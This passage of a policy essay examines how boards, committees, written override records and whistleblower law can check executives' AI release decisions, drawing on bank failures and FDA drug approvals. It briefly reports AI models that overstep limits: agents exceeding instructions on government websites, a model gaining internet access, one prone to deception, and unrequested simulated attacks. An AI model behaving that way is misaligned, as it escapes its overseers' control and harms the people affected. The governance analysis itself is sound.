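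A company can also decide in advance who bears the burden of proof. OpenAI already treats some models as dangerous when it cannot rule the danger out, which puts the burden on the people who want to launch. People are most likely to abandon this rule late on the evening before a release, when a reviewer strongly suspects a problem but has no numbers to support it. A written default could block the launch while an objection is unresolved, unless someone with the authority signs an override. Under that default, Thiokol's engineers would not have had to prove that launching was unsafe.

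Career protection would be easy to add. OpenAI could give members of the Safety Advisory Group longer terms and require someone other than the chief executive to approve any decision to remove a member or not reappoint them.

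## Can a board stop executives on whom it depends for information?

A board of directors is the obvious body to approve the removal of a safety reviewer, since at most companies it can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. But most directors have other jobs, meet a few times a year and learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they supervise. OpenAI's directors heard about Microsoft's test in India only because an employee mentioned it. Bank directors have had the same problem for much longer, and two of the worst failures are unusually well documented.

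### How Lehman Brothers outgrew its limits

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, collapsed in September 2008. In a 2010 report, its bankruptcy examiner, Anton Valukas, found that from 2006 Lehman's management had used more of the bank's own money to buy commercial property, lend to heavily indebted companies and take stakes in private businesses. These investments were hard to sell quickly.

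Lehman had a firm-wide limit on how much it could put at risk. Management raised it from $2.3 billion in 2006 to $3.3 billion for 2007, to $3.5 billion during 2007, and to $4 billion for 2008, an increase of 74%. The same $3.4 billion of risk would therefore have broken the limit early in 2007 and complied with it later that year. Lehman still exceeded the limit for several months. Executives treated separate limits on property and on loans to indebted companies as guidelines, and Lehman exceeded those too.

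A growing bank can have good reasons to raise a limit, and Lehman's executives had the authority to do it. They could therefore end a breach by raising the limit, without asking anyone.

Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, had opposed the build-up of these investments. In September 2007 management replaced her with Christopher O'Meara, who had been the chief financial officer, and moved her to a job in government relations. Michael Gelband, the head of the division that traded bonds and loans, had also resisted the strategy, and he had left that spring.

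Lehman's directors knew that the firm was taking more risk, and they supported the strategy, but they had poor information about how much it could lose. Their finance and risk committee met twice a year. Lehman ran monthly stress tests, which estimate losses in a crisis, and periodically reported the results to the board. The tests left out its commercial property, its stakes in private businesses and, for a time, the loans it had promised to indebted companies. A director could therefore have read every result without learning how much Lehman might lose on the investments that worried Antoncic.

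Management also made the bank look less indebted at the end of each quarter by recording some short-term borrowing as sales, a technique called Repo 105. In the second quarter of 2008 this removed about $50 billion from the balance sheet. Directors told Valukas that they had not known about it. That June an employee, Matthew Lee, described it to the bank's auditors, Ernst & Young. According to Valukas, the auditors met the board's audit committee the next day and did not mention what Lee had told them. Ernst & Young said its work had met professional standards, and a lawyer for Richard Fuld, the chief executive, said Fuld had not known what the transactions were.

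Valukas thought there was enough evidence to sue Fuld and three former finance chiefs over Repo 105. He found no such case against the other directors, because the law allowed them to rely on what management told them. This seems fair to the directors, though it also makes a board harder to blame when executives tell it less.

### Credit Suisse and a client nobody reported

Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when Archegos, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, could not cover its losses on a few large bets. The bank had earned less than $20 million from Archegos in 2020, so the loss was at least 275 times that year's revenue from the firm. The bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate and published the report that July.

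The bank's risk systems showed by the summer of 2020 that its estimated exposure to Archegos was many times the $20 million limit. A committee of senior managers discussed Archegos in September, but not again until 8 March 2021, less than three weeks before the default. Meanwhile, staff were trying to persuade Archegos to put up more collateral, and Archegos cancelled three calls about this in its last week. Earlier in March, the bank had paid Archegos $2.4 billion at Archegos's request, because the client's bets were temporarily winning.

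Paul, Weiss found no fraud, and no sign that the traders had misled the risk staff. It blamed a "lackadaisical attitude" towards risk among managers who had the figures but did not act on them. Nobody had taken the problem to the bank's chief executive or its board. Credit Suisse dismissed nine people and recovered about $70 million in pay.

Lehman's executives knew about their breaches and chose to continue. Credit Suisse's directors may have had no such decision to review. Both banks relied on managers choosing to pass bad news upwards. A company can avoid this by making the reports automatic. For example, any breach that lasts ten days could go to the board's risk committee in a standard form, whether or not a manager thinks it is important.

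### Do independent risk officers reduce risk?

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tested this in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) at just over 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They scored the strength of each bank's risk function on measures including whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee was. Pay is only a rough measure of influence, though outsiders can check it.

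Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on the worst trading days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year also predicted a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

A risk officer's seniority may not be what makes a bank safer, since a cautious bank may both promote its risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of differences between banks that never change. It does not remove the effect of changes within a bank, such as a new, more careful chief executive who both promotes the risk officer and cuts dangerous lending.

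*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, 2012) found that American banks had better returns in 2007 and 2008 if the risk officer reported directly to the board instead of to the chief executive. The reporting line may not have caused the better returns, since a board that insists on hearing from the risk officer is probably more attentive in other ways.

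A third study, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, 2017), is less encouraging. It followed 157 banks and found that those that appointed a chief risk officer went on to use more of the new, complex derivatives. One explanation it offers is that trading managers policed themselves less once someone else was responsible for policing risk. The three studies' results can all be true if appointing a chief risk officer does little good, or even some harm, when the officer lacks standing and access.

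Regulators gave risk officers more protection after the crisis. A 2013 European Union directive forbids a bank to remove its head of risk without prior approval from the directors who supervise management, and gives the head of risk direct access to those directors. The Basel Committee, where banking regulators agree on common standards, recommended in 2015 that the board approve any such removal, and that the bank disclose it publicly and discuss the reasons with its regulator.

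At Lehman, such a rule would have forced Fuld to explain to the directors why he wanted a different risk officer. They supported his strategy and would probably have agreed. But Antoncic had a lot to tell them, and they might have asked for her side first.

Executives can still sideline a risk officer without removing her, for instance by leaving her out of meetings, or they can leave the job empty. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, the year before it failed. According to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review, when the bank's model showed too much exposure to rising interest rates, managers changed the model's assumptions, which lowered the reported risk without reducing the actual risk.

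### What the law expects of directors

Many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's courts decide what duties their directors owe. Since the *Caremark* case of 1996, directors have had a duty to oversee the company's compliance with the law. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if the directors made no effort to set up a system for reporting problems, or set one up but consciously ignored it. They must show bad faith, not just carelessness. The judge in *Caremark* called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

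For years nearly all such claims failed early. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made them somewhat more credible. Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker, had sold products containing listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and three people died. Its managers had received worrying test results for years. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The minutes showed that managers told directors some of the good news about safety but left out the bad.

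Blue Bell's directors replied that the company followed food regulations and that managers regularly discussed operations with them. Delaware's Supreme Court did not accept this as grounds for dismissal. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves. The court assumed the allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and did not rule on whether they were.

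Two years later, another Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing. Shareholders alleged that no board committee had specific responsibility for aircraft safety before the two 737 MAX crashes, and that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public-relations problem. The judge let the claim against the directors proceed, and they settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing, without admitting wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience and an ombudsperson for the employees who certify its aircraft.

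The Boeing settlement was unusually large, and the directors personally paid none of it. Shareholder claims can still easily fail, as one did against the directors of SolarWinds. Hackers had broken into government agencies through malicious code they hid in the company's software. The board committee in charge of cybersecurity had not reported to the full board for about two years. A judge dismissed the case in 2022, finding the directors' supervision poor but not in bad faith. He also noted that they had not let the company break the law.

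Releasing a dangerous AI model used to break few specific rules. OpenAI has now written a framework to satisfy Californian and European law, so directors who knowingly let executives ignore it would be in a weaker legal position than SolarWinds's directors were. Shareholders would still have to prove what the directors knew. A 2025 change to Delaware law generally limits them to inspecting formal records such as minutes and board papers, so they would struggle to find a warning that executives had kept out of those records.

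In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge ruled that a company's officers also have a duty to watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them upwards. Shareholders could therefore also sue a head of safety who hid a failed test from the directors, though they would again have to show bad faith.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, weeks after the company's top safety executive resigned and the company effectively disbanded his team, according to Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards*. Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors leading the committee, with Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, so he was helping to supervise his own safety decisions. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* describes the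 committee's job as making recommendations to the whole board, which means it could only advise.

Both arrangements changed that September. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that the committee became an independent oversight body with authority to delay launches. Altman left it, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI (2025) confirmed that the committee could hold back a major release "until safety concerns are resolved".

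The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained further commitments in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a company under the control of its non-profit foundation:

- The committee belongs to the foundation's board. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- On safety and security, the business's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.
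- The committee's chair may not be a director of the business, but can attend its board meetings and receive the same information as its directors.

A committee's power to hold back a model is stronger than the power OpenAI's directors had in 2023. Their main way to check Altman was to dismiss him, and the staff's threat to leave forced his reinstatement within days. Employees are much less likely to resign over a three-week delay to one model.

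The committee's independence from the business is less complete. In November 2025 its members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency. All but Kolter were also directors of the business. Those three had to set aside shareholders' interests in some discussions but could weigh them in others. One advantage of this overlap is that a director of the business hears about a planned launch sooner than an outsider would.

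The committee's main weakness is that it depends on executives for information. OpenAI said in 2024 that its leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. An executive who had rejected the safety staff's advice could report the test scores accurately and say little about the disagreement. OpenAI could largely prevent this by sending the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation to the committee, unedited, on the day the chief executive receives it.

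Kolter said in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it made particular changes. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, citing confidentiality. Secrecy about the details is reasonable, since they could expose a flaw that attackers could use. Publishing how many releases the committee reviewed each year and how many it delayed would reveal little.

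### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Outsiders elect a majority of Anthropic's board through its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees are barred from directly holding Anthropic shares, so a profitable launch does not enrich them in that way. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, the trustees served one-year terms and chose their own successors.

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Fortune reported that month that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors the trust elects. Public shareholders will therefore have almost no control. The founders can give away their other shares without losing this vote, and each has pledged to donate 80% of their equity. Their control ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the holding company.

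A founder at Anthropic has less power over the board than Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta. If the directors wanted to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a co-founder, he could not first use the founders' votes to replace a majority of the board. The arrangement also protects the board from investors who want faster launches.

The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. Under the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. If a similar rule still applies after the listing, the founders could block such a change with their 50.1%, but would need other shareholders' support to pass one.

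The trustees elect directors but do not approve model releases, so their influence depends on whether those directors ask hard questions. The directors get most of their information from Anthropic's staff, just as OpenAI's directors get most of theirs from OpenAI's staff. Under Anthropic's older policy, high-risk cases went to both the board and the trust, so the trustees at least had a chance to notice if the directors did not react.

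### What stopped OpenAI in 2026?

OpenAI held back training or a release three times in about two months in 2026. These are the best public examples of safety concerns stopping a leading AI company, so they might show whether a board can stop its executives.

The first followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then let them resume one by one as it judged them safe. On the night of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in its coming model, Astra. It had internal test results from the previous few days and the views of experts, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release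 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it also promised to slow development until the right safeguards were in place, which its framework required.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. The company did not say how much this had cost, but wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

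Neither post mentions the Safety and Security Committee. Altman defended the decision on X, writing that "we always said we would take action" if abilities outran safety work. This suggests he supported the pause, but it doesn't establish who proposed it.

The same month, Anthropic decided that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted the two companies, which were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Their models and safeguards differed, so both could have been right. But each company judged its own models, and outsiders had only limited means of checking those judgements.

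OpenAI paused model training again in September. The public learned of the pause on Friday 25 September, hours after the company said it was reviewing incidents in which its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission's site and posted it elsewhere online. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

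OpenAI later said the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and linked it to a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. If those dates are right, the company stopped work five days before the public heard about it, which makes bad publicity a less likely explanation than the timing first suggested.

The third decision was to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. OpenAI announced this the day before its annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task.

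Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. OpenAI said it would use the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, so it would still benefit from much of what it had spent on training.

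| Decision | Main evidence | Who is known to have decided? | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August: Astra slowed, training paused | Internal tests, experts' views and the Hugging Face attack | No named person, though Altman defended it | Two weeks of training, and a longer delay to the largest run |
| September: training paused | A research model's access to the internet | No named person | About 11 days of training and evaluation |
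| September: GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | Alignment tests | No named person, though Jain explained it | A launch planned for October |

In all three cases, the evidence came largely from OpenAI's own staff and systems, and the company did not say what the board's committee knew or did. The committee may have pressed for each decision in private, or executives may have made the decisions and told the committee afterwards. The cases are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes accept a delay, but much weaker evidence that the directors could impose one on leaders who wanted to launch.

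The delay also had benefits for OpenAI. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that more researchers would have gone without the August pause. Some people also suspect that such announcements are meant to advertise how powerful the models are. Jackson doubts this, because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of danger, and some users responded to the loss of GPT-6.1 Astra by promising to switch to Anthropic. He credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should be the one to make it.

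Directors can get some of their evidence from outside management. On the day OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, the model had carried out attacks nobody asked for, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Any director could read that report without asking an executive for it. The committee could also hire outside testers from its own budget and have them send their findings to Kolter before a release.

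## Does writing an override down restrain it?

Directors can respond to an override only if they hear about it. With a written record sent straight to them, they wouldn't have to rely on an executive to be candid, and having to write it might make the executive reconsider. But NASA kept flying the shuttle even though Lawrence Mulloy's six waivers were all on file.

Drug regulation offers a fuller test, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its overrides. When a senior official approves a drug against the reviewers' advice, the agency releases the reviews and the official's reasons. A 2007 law requires it to explain such disagreements. FDA officials earn nothing from a drug's launch, so a record should restrain them more easily than it would an executive with a product to sell.

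### Eteplirsen, 2016

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that affects about one boy in 3,300. Boys with the disease make little or no working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. Most stop walking by 12 or 13 and die in their thirties or early forties.

In 2016 FDA reviewers advised against approving eteplirsen, a Duchenne drug from Sarepta Therapeutics. The main trial had only 12 boys, and the drug raised dystrophin to less than half a percent of the normal level. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve it anyway. Ellis Unger, a senior official who had overseen the review, appealed to the head of the agency, Robert Califf, and warned that the drug might be a "scientifically elegant placebo". Califf let Woodcock's decision stand.

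Eteplirsen received accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it changes something, such as a protein level, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The drug's maker must then confirm the benefit. Ten years later, Sarepta (2026) still lists eteplirsen under accelerated approval, with the benefit unconfirmed. A trial of two similar Sarepta drugs missed its main goal in 2025. Sarepta attributed the result partly to the pandemic and has applied for full approval of both drugs anyway.

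Unger could formally appeal to someone above the person who overruled him, and the whole argument was public. Few safety reviewers at AI companies have such a process. He still lost, and publishing the argument did not bring the confirming evidence any sooner.

### The first Elevidys memo

Elevidys, also from Sarepta, is a single-infusion gene therapy that uses a virus to carry the gene for a shortened form of dystrophin into the patient's muscles. In a trial of 41 boys aged 4 to 7, those who received it did no better overall than the others on the North Star scale, which scores how well a child moves. The FDA's clinical and statistical reviewers did not recommend approval.

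Peter Marks, who ran the centre responsible for gene therapies, overruled them in June 2023. In his *Center Director Decisional Memo*, he conceded that the trial showed no benefit overall or among boys of 6 and 7. But boys of 4 and 5 had gained 4.3 points on Elevidys and 1.9 on placebo. He found this "compelling", although Sarepta had not planned a separate test of that group. He argued that a difference by age made biological sense because muscles often begin to decline at about six. Outside advisers had also voted 8–6 for accelerated approval.

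Marks approved the drug only for boys aged 4 and 5 who could walk, and on condition that a larger trial confirmed the benefit. He also warned that an ineffective gene therapy could harm a child by leaving antibodies that ruled out a better therapy later.

He had begun to influence the case before he wrote the memo. BioPharma Dive, citing the news site Stat, reported that he had pushed for the advisers' meeting after learning that the reviewers were leaning towards rejection. He also urged the reviewers to consider families' videos of treated boys, according to Citeline's *Let's Go To The Video*. A director may reasonably do both, but reviewers who know what their director wants are under some pressure even before anyone overrules them.

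### The second memo

Sarepta designed the larger trial, which had 125 boys, to detect a difference of 2.2 points on the North Star scale. The difference after a year was 0.65 points, which could easily have been chance. Among boys aged 4 and 5 it was 1.32 points, about half the difference Marks had relied on in 2023, and also not statistically significant.

Some timed tests went better. Compared with the placebo group, treated boys improved by 0.64 seconds at getting up from the floor, 0.42 seconds over ten metres and 0.36 seconds on four stairs. Sarepta asked the FDA to approve Elevidys for Duchenne patients of any age, including those who could no longer walk.

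The reviewers again recommended rejection. A trial that measures many outcomes has many chances of a lucky result, and Sarepta had not planned a correction for this. The *BLA Integrated Clinical and Clinical Pharmacology Review Memorandum* (Singer and Wang, 2024) leaves out the usual measures of statistical significance because the reviewers considered them so misleading. The reviewers also had data on only eight patients who could not walk. Lola Fashoyin-Aje, who headed the office of clinical evaluation, agreed with them in the FDA's *Office Director Memorandum*, as did her superior, Nicole Verdun. Fashoyin-Aje thought the drug might help some boys and wanted another trial in whichever group seemed most promising. She wrote that Marks's broad approval would make such a trial "highly infeasible", presumably because few families would risk a placebo when they could get the drug from a doctor.

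Marks approved it in June 2024 for patients aged 4 and over, with full approval for those who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not. In his second *Center Director Decisional Memo*, he acknowledged that the trial had missed its main goal but argued that the timed tests, earlier studies and the biology together were enough. The FDA had approved two other Duchenne drugs based on such tests. He also argued that patients who could not walk had few or no alternatives as their condition worsened.

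The case for him is stronger than the trial's failure suggests. The trial measured one main outcome and nine secondary ones. Even with a crude correction that divides the usual 5% threshold by ten, the results for getting up and for the ten-metre test both pass, the second only just. Boys aged 6 and 7, whom he had left out in 2023, improved at least as much on those two tests as the younger boys did. If the drug works, a boy who waited three years for another trial might have lost the ability to walk by the time it ended.

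However, this correction doesn't account for the separate analyses by age, and nobody chose it before seeing the results. It also doesn't show whether half a second matters to a child. The evidence was much weaker for patients who could not walk. Six of them had lost 3.8 points on a test of arm movement, while untreated patients in a separate study had lost 6.3.

### Deaths and restrictions

In June 2025 the FDA warned that two boys who could not walk had died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys. Sarepta paused shipments for patients who could not walk. A third patient then died in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy, and in July the FDA asked the company to stop shipping Elevidys altogether. BioSpace's *Sarepta Stands Ground Against HHS Request To Stop Elevidys Shipments* reported that the company refused at first. Sarepta said it had learned of the request from the media. It agreed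 to pause shipments within days, and before the end of the month the FDA let it resume them for patients who could walk.

In November the FDA withdrew approval for patients who could not walk. It added its most prominent type of warning to the label and required a safety study of about 200 patients. These changes addressed concerns doctors had raised from the start, according to BioCentury's *FDA’s label changes to Sarepta’s Elevidys address physician concerns* (2025).

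The reviewers had not predicted the deaths. Fashoyin-Aje called the known risks acceptable but objected that nobody had shown a benefit. If Marks had followed their advice, though, patients who could not walk would probably have received the drug only in trials, so fewer of them would have faced the danger.

Elevidys remains on sale for patients aged 4 and over who can walk, and brought in $98.1 million in the second quarter of 2026. Sarepta is testing it with sirolimus, which suppresses the immune system, in patients who cannot walk. Sarepta expects the first full results in early 2027.

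Some newer evidence also favours Marks. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Sarepta Shares Topline Three-Year EMBARK Data for ELEVIDYS in Ambulatory Duchenne Patients* (2026) relays the company's announcement that boys treated at the start of the larger trial were doing significantly better after three years. However, the placebo group received Elevidys after the first year, so the trial no longer had an untreated group to compare them with. Marks himself wrote in 2023 that comparisons with patients outside a trial were not helpful in judging this drug.

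### What publication achieved

Both of Marks's decisions were formal overrides. He had the authority, he signed his written reasons, and the commissioner and Congress could read them. Doctors and families could also read his first memo, which the FDA's *ELEVIDYS* page lists alongside the approval letter.

Critics could therefore argue with his reasoning instead of guessing at it. Public Citizen, a consumer group, quoted the clinical review's account of the override in its case against the drug. Outsiders can also check his figures. His second memo gives the improvement in the speed of getting up as 0.4, with a confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.07. He presumably meant 0.04, which is still above the smallest change patients would notice, so the error does not affect his argument. Singer and Wang note that the review team had not reviewed his memo. The team would probably have caught the error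 if it had seen a draft.

Publication did not prevent Marks's second override, in 2024, which was the third time a senior FDA official had overruled staff to approve a Sarepta drug for Duchenne. It also left Marks, rather than an independent judge, to decide whether the larger trial had met the condition he had set for the first approval. He left the FDA in 2025 after a dispute over vaccines. His successor, Vinay Prasad, had publicly criticised the 2024 decision, but the restrictions still came only after patients had died.

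The need to publish may have restrained officials in ways that left no record, so nobody can count the overrides it prevented. Marks might have approved Elevidys for more boys in 2023 if he had not had to defend each age group in writing. Other officials may have dropped overrides they could not justify.

### When exceptions become routine

FDA overrides are rare enough for people to read each one. Hospitals show what can happen when an override takes only a click.

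Some hospitals let staff open a patient's record outside their normal permissions if they give a reason. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied a month of such access in Norway in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006). Staff had used the exception for more than half of the patients whose records they opened. Many chose a ready-made reason or typed something uninformative, and the log was too large for anyone to audit for misuse. Most of the staff were probably just treating patients in situations the normal permissions didn't cover. Røstad and Edsberg suggested using the more informative reasons to improve those permissions, so that fewer people would need the exception.

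Doctors also override most of the automatic warnings they get about prescriptions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review, found override rates between 49% and 96%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (Felisberto et al., 2024) puts the average at about 90% for warnings about dangerous drug combinations.

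A high override rate doesn't mean that the doctors are careless. In a 2018 study, Adrian Wong and colleagues examined 2,448 overrides in intensive care and judged 82% of them appropriate. But actual or potential harm followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. The inappropriate overrides were fewer than a fifth of the total but accounted for more than half of the actual or potential harm. Someone can't tell from the overall rate alone which overrides to worry about.

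An AI company could easily end up in the same position if its gates flag every minor update. Executives would get used to signing exceptions, and the one serious warning would look like the others. A company could guard against this by reviewing any control after, say, its third exception in six months. It would then have to fix the control or start enforcing it.

### What to write down

The Elevidys record was better than anything AI companies are known to publish about their overrides, but it lacked some useful parts.

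| Part of the record | Elevidys in 2024 | A possible rule for an AI release |
|---|---|---|
| The objection, in the objector's words | Yes, in signed reviews | Managers may add comments but not edit it |
| A named decider | Yes, Marks | One executive, even if a committee discussed it |
| Written reasons | Yes, 11 pages | An answer to each objection |
| Conditions | A trial for patients who could not walk, due to finish in May 2027 | At most 1,000 users, with daily monitoring |
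| An expiry date | None | 30 days, unless someone signs again |
| A recipient outside the decider's control | The commissioner and the public | A board committee, on the same day |
| A later review | No fixed date | After 30 days, by someone other than the decider |

The expiry date would probably change executives' behaviour most. The FDA's approval of Sarepta's drug for patients who could not walk had no end date, so the agency had to act to remove it, and in July 2025 it had to ask Sarepta to stop shipping. If an exception lapses after 30 days, the person who wants to continue has to get it renewed. An AI company can usually withdraw a model quickly when an exception lapses, but an expiry date would be useless for a model whose weights it has published, because it cannot recall them.

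The log also needs protection from later changes. OpenAI wants records of its AI agents' actions that nobody can alter, and executives' decisions should be recorded the same way.

Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a broader version in October 2026 that would attach a named person to every consequential decision about an AI system. Before anyone acts, the record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still stop or undo it. Someone would add the outcome later. The record would also cover earlier choices that shape a release, such as which incidents staff classed as minor. An outside supervisor would read the full record, while the public would get a summary that named anyone who had overridden a warning but not the people who had raised it.

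If a decision turned out badly, reviewers would check whether the decision-maker had disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings in writing. They would not punish a reasonable decision for a bad result. Otherwise executives might avoid reasonable but risky decisions, like surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that a company may log a real challenge only after the decision has been made. The record then shows that somebody heard the dissent, but not that it could have changed anything. The Elevidys papers show how hard this is to judge from outside. Singer and Wang's review is dated 18 June 2024, two days before the approval, and already mentions that Marks was overriding them. Marks wrote that he had read the reviews and discussed the issues with the team, so he probably heard their objections in time, but the date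 on the review cannot prove it. A log could settle this by recording when the objection arrived and preventing the executive from signing until, say, a day later, except in an emergency.

### An invented year

Suppose an AI company's log shows 40 release reviews in a year. Reviewers objected in six, and executives overrode five of those objections and reported one of the overrides to the board.

An auditor could establish from this that one release in eight went ahead over an objection. If the rules require executives to report every override to the board, they broke the rules four times, even if all four launches were sensible.

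Six objections are too few to conclude that the executives ignore their reviewers, even though they overrode five of them (83%). Executives who sided with their reviewers half the time, on average, would still override at least five out of six in about 11% of years. The auditor would have to read the five memos to judge whether the reasons were good. Good results afterwards would not show that they were, just as six safe flights did not show that the shuttle's seals were sound.

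The board saw only one of the five objections, and the executives may have chosen the mildest. To check, the auditor could ask an outside expert who doesn't know which one the board saw to rank all five by seriousness.

The other 34 reviews, with no logged objection, are harder to interpret. The models may have been fine, or a manager may have removed an objection before it reached the log, as may have happened with Bard. A launch that skipped review would not be among the 40, though the company's servers might still have a trace of it. If the number of objections fell from six to two the next year, the models might have improved or the reviewers might have given up. To find out which, the auditor would have to ask the reviewers in confidence.

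## What can employees, regulators and outside supervisors do when internal checks fail?

Employees are usually the first to know about an informal override, but an auditor who asks safety reviewers in confidence why they have stopped objecting will learn little unless the reviewers feel free to answer. Much of the public evidence about OpenAI comes from people who had left, and in 2024 it emerged that the company had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it.

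### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also barred them from revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo was one of the few people known to have refused.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, with his signature, that gave OpenAI similar powers over equity. Chief executives sign many documents, so this doesn't prove that he had read the clause. For the same reason, a signature doesn't prove that someone has thought about a decision.

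Within days OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promise. OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity, but a threat like this can keep people quiet for years even if the company never carries it out.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them involved no illegal act. They asked companies to provide an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish people who went public after those routes had failed.

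The Washington Post reported a further complaint that July. Anonymous whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements made employees give up federal rewards for reporting wrongdoing and ask permission before talking to regulators. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The commission is not known to have announced a finding.

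### Whom the law protects now

California met some of the letter's demands with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that could kill more than 50 people. Developers also may not use contracts to stop these employees from making such reports.

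Reporting a violation of SB 53 may be more useful against overrides than reporting a danger. The law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an employee can report a launch that broke the framework without proving that the model is dangerous.

Large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must update them every month. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for anyone a report accuses. Directors therefore no longer have to rely entirely on executives' candour or chance remarks from employees.

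The protection has some large gaps. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester would qualify, but a product engineer or a contractor who discovers a skipped review might not. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring in 2026 might have had protection for their emails, but probably not for talking to the New York Times. California's older whistleblower law protects employees more broadly, but only if they reasonably believe somebody has broken a law.

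Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect contractors as well as employees, cover reports of serious dangers that break no law, and prevent companies from using contracts to waive these protections. An employee who won a claim could get the job back with double back pay. Congress did not pass the bill that year, and there is no sign that it has since.

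### What companies must publish and report

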